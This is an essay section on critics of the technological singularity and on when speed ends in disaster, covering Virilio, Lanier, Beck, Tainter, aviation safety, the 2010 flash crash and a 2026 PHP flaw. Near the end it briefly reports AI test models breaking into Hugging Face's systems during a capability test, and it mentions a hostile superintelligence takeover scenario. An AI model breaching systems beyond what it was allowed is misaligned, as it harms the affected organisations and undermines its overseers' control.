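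Modis also soon revised the count of zero. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) adds AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023, fourteen years after the exponential's first predicted date and ten years before the S-curve's. Modis then fitted a new curve to fourteen milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and moved the next milestone to about 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, written in May, Modis (2026) keeps that forecast and expects diminishing returns afterwards.

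This makes the scientific results of 2026 awkward for Modis. At its highest point, the new curve corresponds to a wait of about 27 years, so milestones should never come closer together than that. If the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the design of viruses from scratch mark a new break in history, the wait since 2023 was only three years, and the complexity added was about nine times the curve's maximum. Modis could reply that these results belong to the AI milestone he has already counted, since he routinely groups related events. That would save the curve, but only because he decides what counts as one milestone. At the least, the conclusion in 2021 that the big breaks had stopped now looks premature.

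The decline Modis predicts is pure extrapolation, because all thirteen points he used to fit the curve come before its peak. He supports the prediction by noting that complexity follows the growth of world population with a delay of about 25 years, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. That link should weaken if AI systems do more of the research. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty, but his own work still has this problem after a quarter-century of experience with these lists. For the 2025 update, he took 25 of his 128 candidate events from ChatGPT, after checking and editing them, and did not estimate systematic error.

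### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the German philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann doubted that technology was speeding up at all. He compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve, and although people had walked on the Moon, little had come of it.

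Nordmann too chose which events to count, and a fall in child mortality leaves fewer deaths for later inventions to prevent, so his comparison is poor evidence that technology had slowed down. It is better evidence against the promise of transcendence, because it distinguishes how fast technology advances from how much people's lives improve. Computing power had doubled dozens of times since his birth without changing his life as much as electricity and antibiotics had changed his grandmother's.

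Nordmann also objected to applying the growth of one technology to others. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from their brains, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected such links to be as fast as speech by 2020. They overlooked that users had to concentrate intensely to send each bit, and that researchers didn't know how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain. These problems also apply to Kurzweil's merger, which needs a far closer connection than speech. Cheaper chips would help with the engineering, but researchers would still have to work out what to connect.

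Nordmann blamed the popularity of such forecasts partly on the way scientists collaborate. An engineer, a physiologist and an economist on the same project have to take one another's claims on trust, so researchers who would challenge an outrageous claim in their own field let one from another field pass. He worried that the forecasts distracted people from problems that technology was already causing.

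### The techno-Rapture

Other critics attribute the singularity's appeal to religion. In the Christian belief known as the Rapture, Jesus returns and believers become immortal without dying. Kelly calls the singularity a "techno Rapture" because anyone who lives long enough to reach it is supposed to become immortal. The philosopher John Gray compared it to apocalyptic myths in which one event interrupts history and transforms the world. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had complained in 2000 about the movement's eschatology, its beliefs about the end of the world.

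Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, starting with physics and chemistry and ending when intelligence spreads out from Earth and the universe "wakes up". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini point out that the six epochs turned his law from an observation about computer hardware into an account of the purpose of the universe. They also note that his ideas strongly resemble those of the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

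None of this shows that Kurzweil is wrong. A treatment for ageing would work just as well if its inventors had religious motives. But the resemblance to religion may explain why people find the singularity attractive, and it is a good reason to give little weight to how many of them believe in it or how fervently. It also suggests where to look for wishful thinking. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, so he might live to see it. That is a reason to check his published arithmetic.

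The most religious parts of the theory have the least evidence. Kurzweil has more than a century of data on the price of computing but none on immortality. Kelly argues that immortality would not follow even from superhuman AI, because minds might not be portable and intelligence alone might not overcome bodily death quickly. His argument is a stronger objection than the comparison with the Rapture. Anyone who rejects transcendence merely because it sounds religious should also reject the crash, since religious stories about the end of the world contain at least as much destruction as salvation.

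### Mind children

Hans Moravec, the robotics researcher who had adapted Solomonoff's model, thought the future could be a success even if humans did not survive. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that intelligent machines would outgrow biological humans and eventually displace them. He regarded these machines as humanity's descendants. Parents generally hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did, and Moravec thought people could feel the same way about these machines.

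Moravec could welcome the outcome that Vinge feared, so data on computing power cannot settle which of them was right. The comparison with children also overlooks that children do not usually displace everyone in their parents' generation at once, and that parents can be confident their children have experiences. If the machines had no experiences, they might carry on human science and art with no one left to enjoy them.

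Kurzweil's merger was meant to avoid this choice, because people would become the machines. But he also expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as an unaided brain by the end of the century. Whether the original person would survive as part of such an intelligence depends on what a person is. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, since the particles in a body change within weeks while the pattern continues. But a pattern can be copied, and if a machine ran a perfect copy of someone's mind while the original person was still alive, that person would still expect to die.

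Replacing the brain bit by bit, as Kurzweil envisages, avoids making a second copy. It is easier to believe that the same person survives if each change is small and leaves time to adjust, as the changes of growing up do. Runaway progress would leave much less time to adjust.

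## Writers who expected breakdown

Kurzweil thought people would keep up with runaway progress by merging with technology. Other writers agreed that life was speeding up, or at least seemed to be, but they expected breakdown. Readers mostly remember them for single images, such as a shipwreck or a bicycle brake. These vivid images hide how much the writers' arguments differ, and some of the arguments do not depend on speed at all.

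### An accident everywhere at once

The French theorist Paul Virilio (1932–2018) lived through the bombing of Nantes as a boy and later wrote about war, cities and speed. His best-known remark is that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Likewise, trains brought derailments and electricity brought electrocution. So far this is close to a truism, since a technology has to exist before it can fail or cause harm.

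Virilio argued that modern technology lets an accident spread far beyond the place where it starts. A train that derailed in Paris did no harm in Berlin, but networks now carry signals around the world almost instantly, so a failure can reach everyone connected before anybody has time to isolate it. In Dumoucel's 2010 interview *Paul Virilio*, Virilio called accidents that set off further accidents "integral accidents" and gave a stock-market crash as an example.

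Virilio also thought that speed narrows attention. He once drove a Jaguar at more than 200 kilometres per hour, and he observed that a fast driver has to look further ahead and stops seeing what is to the sides, where Virilio believed the real danger usually is. Kellner describes the political version of this worry in *Virilio, War, and Technology*. When weapons and news travel almost instantly, people have less time to debate and reach agreement, and officers may have only minutes to decide whether a computer's warning of an attack is genuine.

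Virilio denied that he was against progress. He told Dumoucel that he was fighting "the propaganda of progress", by which he meant the demand for never-ending acceleration. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Speed, and Power*, he says that people can improve a technical object only by recognising the risk of its accident. Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck* quotes his book *Open Sky* (1997), where he similarly asks readers to examine the hidden side of new technologies.

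Kellner objects that Virilio's own examination was one-sided. His focus on war led him to overlook how computers and new media can spread power more widely, and he never set out a systematic theory of technology. His examples support this criticism. The obituary *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* (2018) lists Seveso, Chernobyl and Fukushima as integral accidents. Seveso, a 1976 dioxin leak from a chemical plant near Milan, was terrible for the nearby towns but hardly worldwide. Virilio's concept of the accident is so broad that it predicts very little. He even applied it to the planned attacks of 11 September 2001.

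A worldwide technology also won't necessarily have a worldwide accident. People ride bicycles all over the world, but the bicycles never all crash at once. They would do so only if they shared a part that could fail everywhere, or if one bicycle's failure could cause others to fail.

Computers sometimes do share such a part. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians spent days repairing many of the machines by hand. This was very nearly the accident Virilio described, although it hit fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers. It spread so fast because CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. The company afterwards promised to release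 such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. Whether an accident becomes worldwide therefore depends partly on how people choose to connect things.

### Fast chips and brittle software

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, had already explained why large programs fail abruptly. A pioneer of virtual reality, he accepted that chips were improving exponentially but denied that software was keeping up. He called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". A worn bicycle chain gets noisy before it snaps, but one wrong character can stop a program that worked a minute earlier.

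Lanier gave several reasons why faster chips do not cure this. One is that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. A program that compares every pair of items in a list makes 45 comparisons for ten items but 190 for twenty. Another is that a computer's parts improve at different rates, and the slowest part holds up the rest. Around 1990, his laptop took an hour to index its files. His much faster laptop of 2000 needed a whole night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

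Programs also have to work with older programs written for other purposes, and the small incompatibilities multiply as software grows. Better chips make this worse because companies rush to release new versions, which leaves programmers little time to make things easier for the programmers who come after them. Lanier expected the outcome to be "a planet of helpdesks", with unemployment solved because almost everyone would work at keeping the computers running.

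Later developments have weakened one part of Lanier's argument. He considered whether Moore's law might let a neural network grow large enough to rewrite its own operating system. He rejected the idea because, in every example he knew, the part of a system that changes quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He also thought people had shown no evidence that they could write software able to design its own successors. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and engineers achieved this by training very large neural networks, which is close to the route Lanier dismissed.

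His point about brittleness has lasted better, as the CrowdStrike failure shows. AI that writes code quickly also produces more code that has to fit together. Whether this leads to the planet of helpdesks depends on whether AI can maintain code as well as write it.

### Dangers that nobody answers for

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck was more worried about harm with no obvious culprit than about harm like that from a faulty update, where everyone knows which company to blame. His 1988 book *Gegengifte* has a subtitle that means "organised irresponsibility". *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) quotes him, in translation, as writing that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane".

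Beck (2008) argues in *Risk Society's 'Cosmopolitan Moment'* that global dangers have outgrown the old safeguards. Industrial societies accepted accidents partly because someone could pay for them. If a factory boiler exploded, a court could identify the owner, an insurer could estimate the odds from earlier explosions, and the victims could receive money. Global dangers undermine each of these steps. Their causes and effects cross borders, so no single court has authority over all of them. Some effects, such as those of nuclear waste, take so long to appear that past experience is a poor guide to the odds. The chain of causes may be too long for anyone to say reliably who did what, as in Beck's example of financial crises. No payment can make up for irrevocable climate change.

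In such cases, everyone involved can follow the rules and truthfully deny having caused the harm. Acceleration makes this worse because insurers and courts have less experience with each new technology. But Beck's argument also applies to technologies that develop slowly, if their effects reach beyond the institutions responsible for them.

There is some evidence for Beck's view that ethics is a weak brake. Hagendorff describes an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, who asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make decisions in eleven ethically difficult situations. Some participants had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and others had not. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that reading a code changes little, which is a narrower conclusion than Beck's. Hagendorff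 blames the lack of enforcement, since such codes are voluntary and people in a hurry find it easiest to skip them. But pressure from employees can work. Google withdrew from Maven, a military AI project, after its staff protested, although Hagendorff suspects that the company's concern for its reputation may also have mattered.

Beck was less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. He thought shared dangers could force hostile countries to co-operate, as the threat of nuclear war had done during the Cold War. But he admitted that such periods of co-operation are short, and that in the financial crisis of 2008 each government had mostly rescued its own banks.

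Beck (2011), in *Living in and coping with world risk society*, used the coolants called CFCs as his perfect example of a danger that nobody had known to look for. In 1974, about 45 years after CFCs were discovered, chemists first warned that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer. Institutions had failed to foresee the danger, but they did deal with it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and production has since almost ended. It helped that scientists could trace the damage to a small family of chemicals from a limited number of manufacturers. Beck's argument is strongest for global dangers where blame is harder to assign.

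### Haste, and the people left behind

Stewart Brand of the Long Now Foundation thought the trouble would start with belief in a singularity. In his essay *The Singularity* (1999), he argued that the prospect of one changes how people behave, whether or not it ever happens. If everything after a certain date is unknowable, planning for it seems pointless. People begin to think in months instead of years and come to see haste as a virtue. Behaviour that others would once have called reckless is now seen as "swift and decisive action".

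Brand described how people around him talked and gave no measurements, but his description fits some later behaviour well. In 2026 Patrick Collison was counting the singularity in days. Hagendorff describes something similar in the AI race between the United States, China and Europe. Once people think of their competitors as enemies, precautions look like obstacles, even if the race is only a story they tell one another.

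Belief in a singularity seems to produce haste mainly in people who also fear a rival. It made Vinge more cautious, and Brand hoped that an early warning would help people avoid the event.

Brand also feared that society would split. People at the leading edge of technology would understand the world, while everyone else would feel the effects of change without seeing where they came from. Lanier expected a split too, but between the rich and the rest. He reasoned that everyone could get richer while the gap between them kept widening. For example, if the wealth of the richest grows by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent, the ratio between them rises tenfold in fifty years. The richest might then buy near-immortality or genetically improved children. Lanier expected this kind of medicine to be too expensive for most people because it would depend on complicated software,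 which he thought would stay bad.

Virilio answered similarly when Dumoucel asked him about Kurzweil. He feared a "genetic bomb" that would divide humanity into natural people and superior artificial ones.

These forecasts assume that the gap opens faster than prices fall. But mobile phones began as a luxury for business executives and reached most of the world's adults within a few decades as prices fell. A treatment that needs years of skilled care for each patient might spread much more slowly, so the gap Lanier predicts in access to medicine is more plausible than the one Brand predicts in understanding of technology.

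### Breakdown without speed

Early in 1940, a few months before he died fleeing the Nazis, the German critic Walter Benjamin made notes for his essay "On the Concept of History". Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of history, and Benjamin suggested in these notes that they might instead be the passengers' attempt to pull the emergency brake. He is often quoted as if he had wanted the world to slow down.

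But a train on the wrong track needs an emergency brake at any speed. Benjamin was criticizing the belief that history carries people towards something better without their help. In the essay, he argued that nothing had corrupted the German working class so much as the idea that it was moving with the current. In his account, people who believe this become complacent and do not resist until it is too late, which would happen just as easily in a century of slow technical change.

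The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter also thought a society could break down without rapid change beforehand. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, soldiers, roads and rules, all of which take labour and energy. They tend to adopt the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition brings less benefit for the labour and energy it takes. Eventually, maintaining them all takes so much that the society has nothing in reserve. A bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have survived then causes it to lose much of its complexity quickly, which is what Tainter means by collapse.

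Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. Plunder paid for the early conquests, but later emperors had to pay for garrisons and administrators out of what farmers produced each year. They put less and less silver in the coins and raised taxes until some peasants abandoned their land. He thought collapse could even be an improvement for people like these, because the state cost them more than it gave them.

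Tainter applied the same reasoning to modern research. Thorstad used the falling returns of research as an argument against an intelligence explosion. If Tainter is right, those falling returns are also a danger, because a society that relies on new solutions gets less and less for what it spends on them. Fast innovation would then postpone the collapse, as it does in Bettencourt's model of cities. But the theory is hard to test because there is no common unit for measuring a society's complexity or the benefits of that complexity. A historian who already knows that Rome fell can therefore easily conclude that its returns had been falling.

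### Why a breakdown is not a takeover

These writers disagree about what would fail and about whether speed has anything to do with it.

| Writer | What fails | Part played by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Virilio | Connected systems, all at once | Failures spread before people can isolate them |
| Lanier | Large programs | Chips improve faster than software |
| Beck | Institutions that assign blame and pay compensation | Small, since the reach of a technology matters more |
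| Brand | Judgement and shared understanding | People who expect acceleration start to hurry |
| Benjamin | Resistance to a wrong course | None |
| Tainter | Reserves for surviving a shock | None |

Because the causes differ, a remedy for one breakdown can make another more likely. The dangers Beck describes seem to require more inspectors, courts and international agreements. Tainter would count each of these as added complexity that society has to pay for.

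All six breakdowns also differ from extinction by a hostile superintelligence, in which a machine pursues goals that conflict with people's and wins. That scenario requires technology that works extremely well, whereas most of the breakdowns happen because something works badly. None of them requires a machine with goals of its own, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still expect any of them.

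Lanier thought the two kinds of disaster were nearly opposites. He presented his fears as an alternative to those of Bill Joy, a software engineer who had warned that machines might push humanity aside. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as the robots were about to take over. He also meant it seriously, and called the faults that madden computer users the best insurance for humanity's survival. If he was right, more reliable software makes the breakdown he feared less likely but increases the risk of a machine takeover.

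The disasters also differ in what comes afterwards. People still lived in Italy after the western empire fell, and technicians restored the computers after the CrowdStrike failure, but an extinction would leave nobody to repair anything. The two kinds of disaster could still be connected, since a company in the kind of hurry Brand described might release a machine it did not understand.

### Why flying became safer

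Virilio told Dumoucel, "The faster you go, the more risks you take." Aviation is the best evidence against him. The Douglas DC-3, the leading airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at roughly 300 kilometres per hour, and the jets of the late 1950s at about 900. In "Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?" (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the risk of death for airline passengers around the world.

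| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold, halving roughly every nine years. The number of passengers rose more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, but the risk fell so much that fewer of them died each year.

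This record counts less against Virilio than it seems to, because airliners did not get faster during those decades. A Boeing 787 cruises at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. The exception was Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Its one fatal crash, in 2000, left it with a far worse record per flight than ordinary jets, though a single crash is weak evidence. The table therefore shows how much safer a technology can become once its speed stops rising. But flying also became safer between the 1930s and the 1950s, while speeds were tripling, so higher speed does not always mean more danger.

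The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows how the improvement came about. It began carrying passengers in 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and investigators blamed the weather. Another fell into the sea off Elba in January 1954. The airline stopped flying its Comets, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and put them back into service in March. Just over two weeks later, a third broke up near Naples. This time the Comets stayed on the ground while engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

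Engineers kept applying the lesson about metal fatigue, but new designs still brought new accidents. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its software, responding to a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and five months later a second one crashed in Ethiopia for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and the grounding in the United States lasted twenty months.

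Barnett and Reig Torra also found that passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were more than thirty times as likely to die as those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups buy many of the same aircraft, so most of the difference probably comes from regulation, training and maintenance.

Aviation is therefore a counterexample to Virilio's statement that more speed always brings more risk. It supports his other idea, that each invention brings its own kind of accident and that people can improve the invention by studying those accidents. But people can learn this way only when accidents are small and separate. The three Comet crashes killed 99 people, and the rest of the world could wait four years for a better aircraft. If every connected system failed at once, investigators would have only one case to study, and they might need the failed systems to study it.

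## What it takes for speed to end in a crash

The designers of the Comet had four years to fix it because passengers could use slower aircraft in the meantime. A driver who sees a tree across the road has a few seconds. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether there is enough time to respond. For a car, that means enough room to stop, which is easy to calculate.

A car travelling at speed v keeps that speed for the reaction time t, while the driver notices the danger and reaches for the brake. It then slows down at a rate a. The total distance it covers is

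d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), the car needs about 39 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 109. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered while the driver reacts and quadruples the distance covered while braking.

If both drivers first see the tree from 80 metres away, the slower car stops with 41 metres to spare. The faster one hits the tree at about 20 metres per second, which is faster than the slower car was going before it braked. Without the tree, neither car crashes. Speed therefore ends in a crash only when there is also an obstacle, the driver reacts late, and the brakes are too weak to stop the car in time.

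Quicker or stronger braking could also prevent the crash, even at the higher speed. An automatic system that braked the instant the tree came into view would stop the faster car in 64 metres. With a human driver, the brakes would have to be almost twice as strong, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage.

### How much changes during the response lag

The car keeps a constant speed until the driver brakes, but a technology that grows exponentially speeds up during the response lag. If its capability doubles at regular intervals, then by the time a countermeasure takes effect, capability has grown by a factor of

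2^(lag/doubling time)

The table gives this factor for a few combinations.

| Response lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 256 |

If an institution takes two years to respond to something that doubles every six months, the thing grows by a factor of 16 in the meantime. If the doubling time falls to three months, the factor rises to 256, and the institution would have to respond within one year to bring it back to 16. The factor depends on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so an institution that used to be quick enough can become too slow without changing. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, although METR's measure of AI task length was doubling roughly every three months up to early 2026. If growth is hyperbolic, the factor is larger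 still, and it has no finite value when the lag runs past the date of the singularity.

A 256-fold rise in capability need not cause 256 times as much harm, because some countermeasures work about equally well against weak and strong opponents. Unplugging a computer from the internet, for example, keeps out remote attackers of any skill. A filter written to recognise last year's attacks is much more likely to fail. The formula is most worrying for countermeasures like the filter, which people design for the danger as it was when they first noticed it.

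### Overshoot in *The Limits to Growth*

Donella Meadows and colleagues studied a similar problem in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. They built a computer model of world population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In the standard run, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then fell steeply before 2100. The 2004 edition gives three causes of any such overshoot: growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to the limit.

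The 1972 book explains the danger of delay with a riddle about a lily that doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. On day 27 it covers only an eighth of the pond, and few owners would be alarmed. But if the owner starts looking for a gardener that day and one takes four days to arrive, the pond will already be covered.

Some harm also continues after people apply the brakes. In one of the book's simulations, the world starts cutting its use of the pesticide DDT in 1970, but the amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years because DDT moves slowly through soil, water and the food chain. A car, by contrast, starts slowing as soon as the brakes grip.

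Overshoot does not always end in collapse. A herd that grows too large for its pasture may shrink a little and settle at a sustainable size if the grass grows back. But if the animals destroy the soil, the pasture can feed fewer of them than before, and the herd collapses. Raising one limit did not help much in the model built by Meadows and colleagues. When they doubled the supply of resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution then stopped it.

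Critics at the University of Sussex replied in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the model left out most technical progress. When they added steady improvement in finding resources and controlling pollution, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The original result therefore depends on assuming that people get better at growing but not at moving the limits. AI raises the same question because it might shorten the response lag as well as the doubling time. How much it helps depends on which it shortens more, and that can vary from case to case.

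### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets are a good place to test these conditions because exchanges record every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The main indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

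The trouble started with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began using an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it would sell faster if other traders panicked and traded more.

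The market could absorb only so much selling. Some traders make their living by buying from people in a hurry to sell and reselling soon afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues found that over the four days these traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

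At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds because a chain of waiting sell orders was about to push the price down by more than a preset amount. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the plunge.

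CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says that the pause led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but slides that the SEC (2010) presented later that month also show the rebound starting at the pause. The regulators' report says that pausing a market can give people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset (reproduced in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Prices turned within seconds of the pause, and the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes while they rose. Since the pressure to sell had not disappeared, the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, though they might have come back anyway once prices were low enough.

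Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. CME Group attributes this to orders that moved to other trading venues when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these orders came from ordinary investors. A brake on one exchange did little to help people whose orders went to another, and regulators later introduced pauses that stop trading in a share on all American exchanges at once.

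Five seconds also isn't long enough for every emergency. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Traders can enter an order in five seconds, but they need longer to work out what an unexpected event means. Some later pauses are longer. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the exchange now pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour outside American trading hours.

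### Crashes too fast for anyone to stop

The flash crash took minutes, which is slow by the standards of trading computers. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes lasting less than a second and a half. They counted an event only if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. They found 18,520 such events, or at least a dozen per trading day on average, including one crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

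People usually need about a second to notice a warning and act on it. Even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of market event sizes changed at about these durations, and they think this is where machines start trading only with one another. Since nobody can intervene that fast, protection has to come from rules that people choose in advance and that take effect automatically.

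However, the stock market survived all these events, and in the examples the study shows, the price recovered almost at once. So a response lag much longer than the crash is not enough to cause lasting harm. Johnson and colleagues suspected a link between the tiny crashes and the 2008 financial crisis, partly because the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. This is weak evidence, since a banking crisis would make bank shares unusually volatile anyway.

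More recently, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared such events across different years in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* and found that liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with, plays the dominant role in causing them, rather than speed. They agree that fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene. But a fast sale does little damage if plenty of people are waiting to buy.

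### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The Chicago exchange's computers could pause trading automatically, but in October 2026 thousands of organisations had to decide for themselves whether to brake. Researchers had found two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run malicious code on a web server without logging in.

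PHP's developers had seen the first sign two years earlier. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) describes how a developer, following up a security audit in 2024, noticed that PHP could behave incorrectly when it ran out of memory. Nobody knew how to exploit this, other problems looked more urgent, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs. The security team wanted its members to agree on a fix, and the discussion stalled.

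On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack. The fix came out on 21 October, so the response lag was 71 days measured from the report, or about two years measured from the first sign.

AI had shortened the time it took to develop an attack. According to researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the flaws had existed for decades, but turning them into an attack was at the edge of what people could do without AI. A human at Calif still decided where the AI should look. On the defending side, Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Since July, PHP's security team had also had to deal with more than a hundred reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

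The Foundation admitted that some of the lag came from ordinary management. It plans to let a majority decide when the team can't agree, and to involve its leaders earlier in difficult cases. These changes should make its next response faster without slowing down AI.

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, but news of the flaws leaked first. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives the timeline in universal time. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, and the PHP team moved the release up to 14:00 the next day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working. By 04:00 on 21 October, ten hours before the new release time, someone was scanning the internet with a tool named after the flaws. Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded attempts on 17 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).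 It is unclear how those attackers had learned of the flaws.

The surest protection during those hours was to go offline. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider this for any system they could not fix immediately. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026) lists services of Japan's finance ministry and the Port of Rotterdam among those that went offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had already taken down many supporting services on 20 October. Its *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026) explains that volunteers manage their own software on the shared machines that run these services, so the foundation could not guarantee that everyone had installed the fix.

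By late October nobody had reported mass exploitation. The first confirmed break-ins affected 25 servers, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). In mid-November, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed successes, though earlier break-ins may still be discovered.

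Most websites neither shut down nor installed the fix promptly, so the shutdowns probably don't explain why attackers did not break into servers in large numbers. Cybernews reports that almost a week after the release, 32.5 million PHP services still showed a vulnerable version number and only 11.2 million showed a fixed one. The first figure overstates how many were vulnerable, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. Even so, a great many servers were probably exposed.

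The better explanation is that the attack was difficult. An attacker needed to know exactly which version and build of PHP a server was running, and had to get past other defences. The shutdowns may have protected particular sites, but this episode is weaker evidence for the value of brakes than the flash crash is. Shutting down was still sensible on 20 October, because nobody knew then how hard the attack would be in practice, and for many sites a day offline is less harmful than a stolen database.

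### Where the comparison with a vehicle breaks down

A car has one driver who can stop it, but the stock exchanges and website owners each controlled only their own brakes. AI development is similarly divided among companies and countries. Metz writes in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. One company's caution therefore does not protect it from another's accident. Any proposal to slow AI also has to deal with the competitive pressure that Vinge described.

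AI also doesn't speed everything up equally. It had made the search for flaws in PHP much faster, but people still took as long as ever to choose a repair. An average of the two speeds would hide the gap that caused the trouble. If AI speeds up repairs as much as attacks, faster progress need not make a crash more likely.

The formula for stopping distance also assumes that the driver recognises the obstacle. The PHP developers saw the problem in 2024 but did not know it was dangerous, and the first warning about CFCs, Beck's example, came decades after people started using them. A careful driver on an unfamiliar road at night goes slowly enough to stop within the reach of the headlights, but people developing a new technology don't know how far ahead they can recognise danger. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't determine a safe speed, and stopping for every possible danger would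 prevent any progress.

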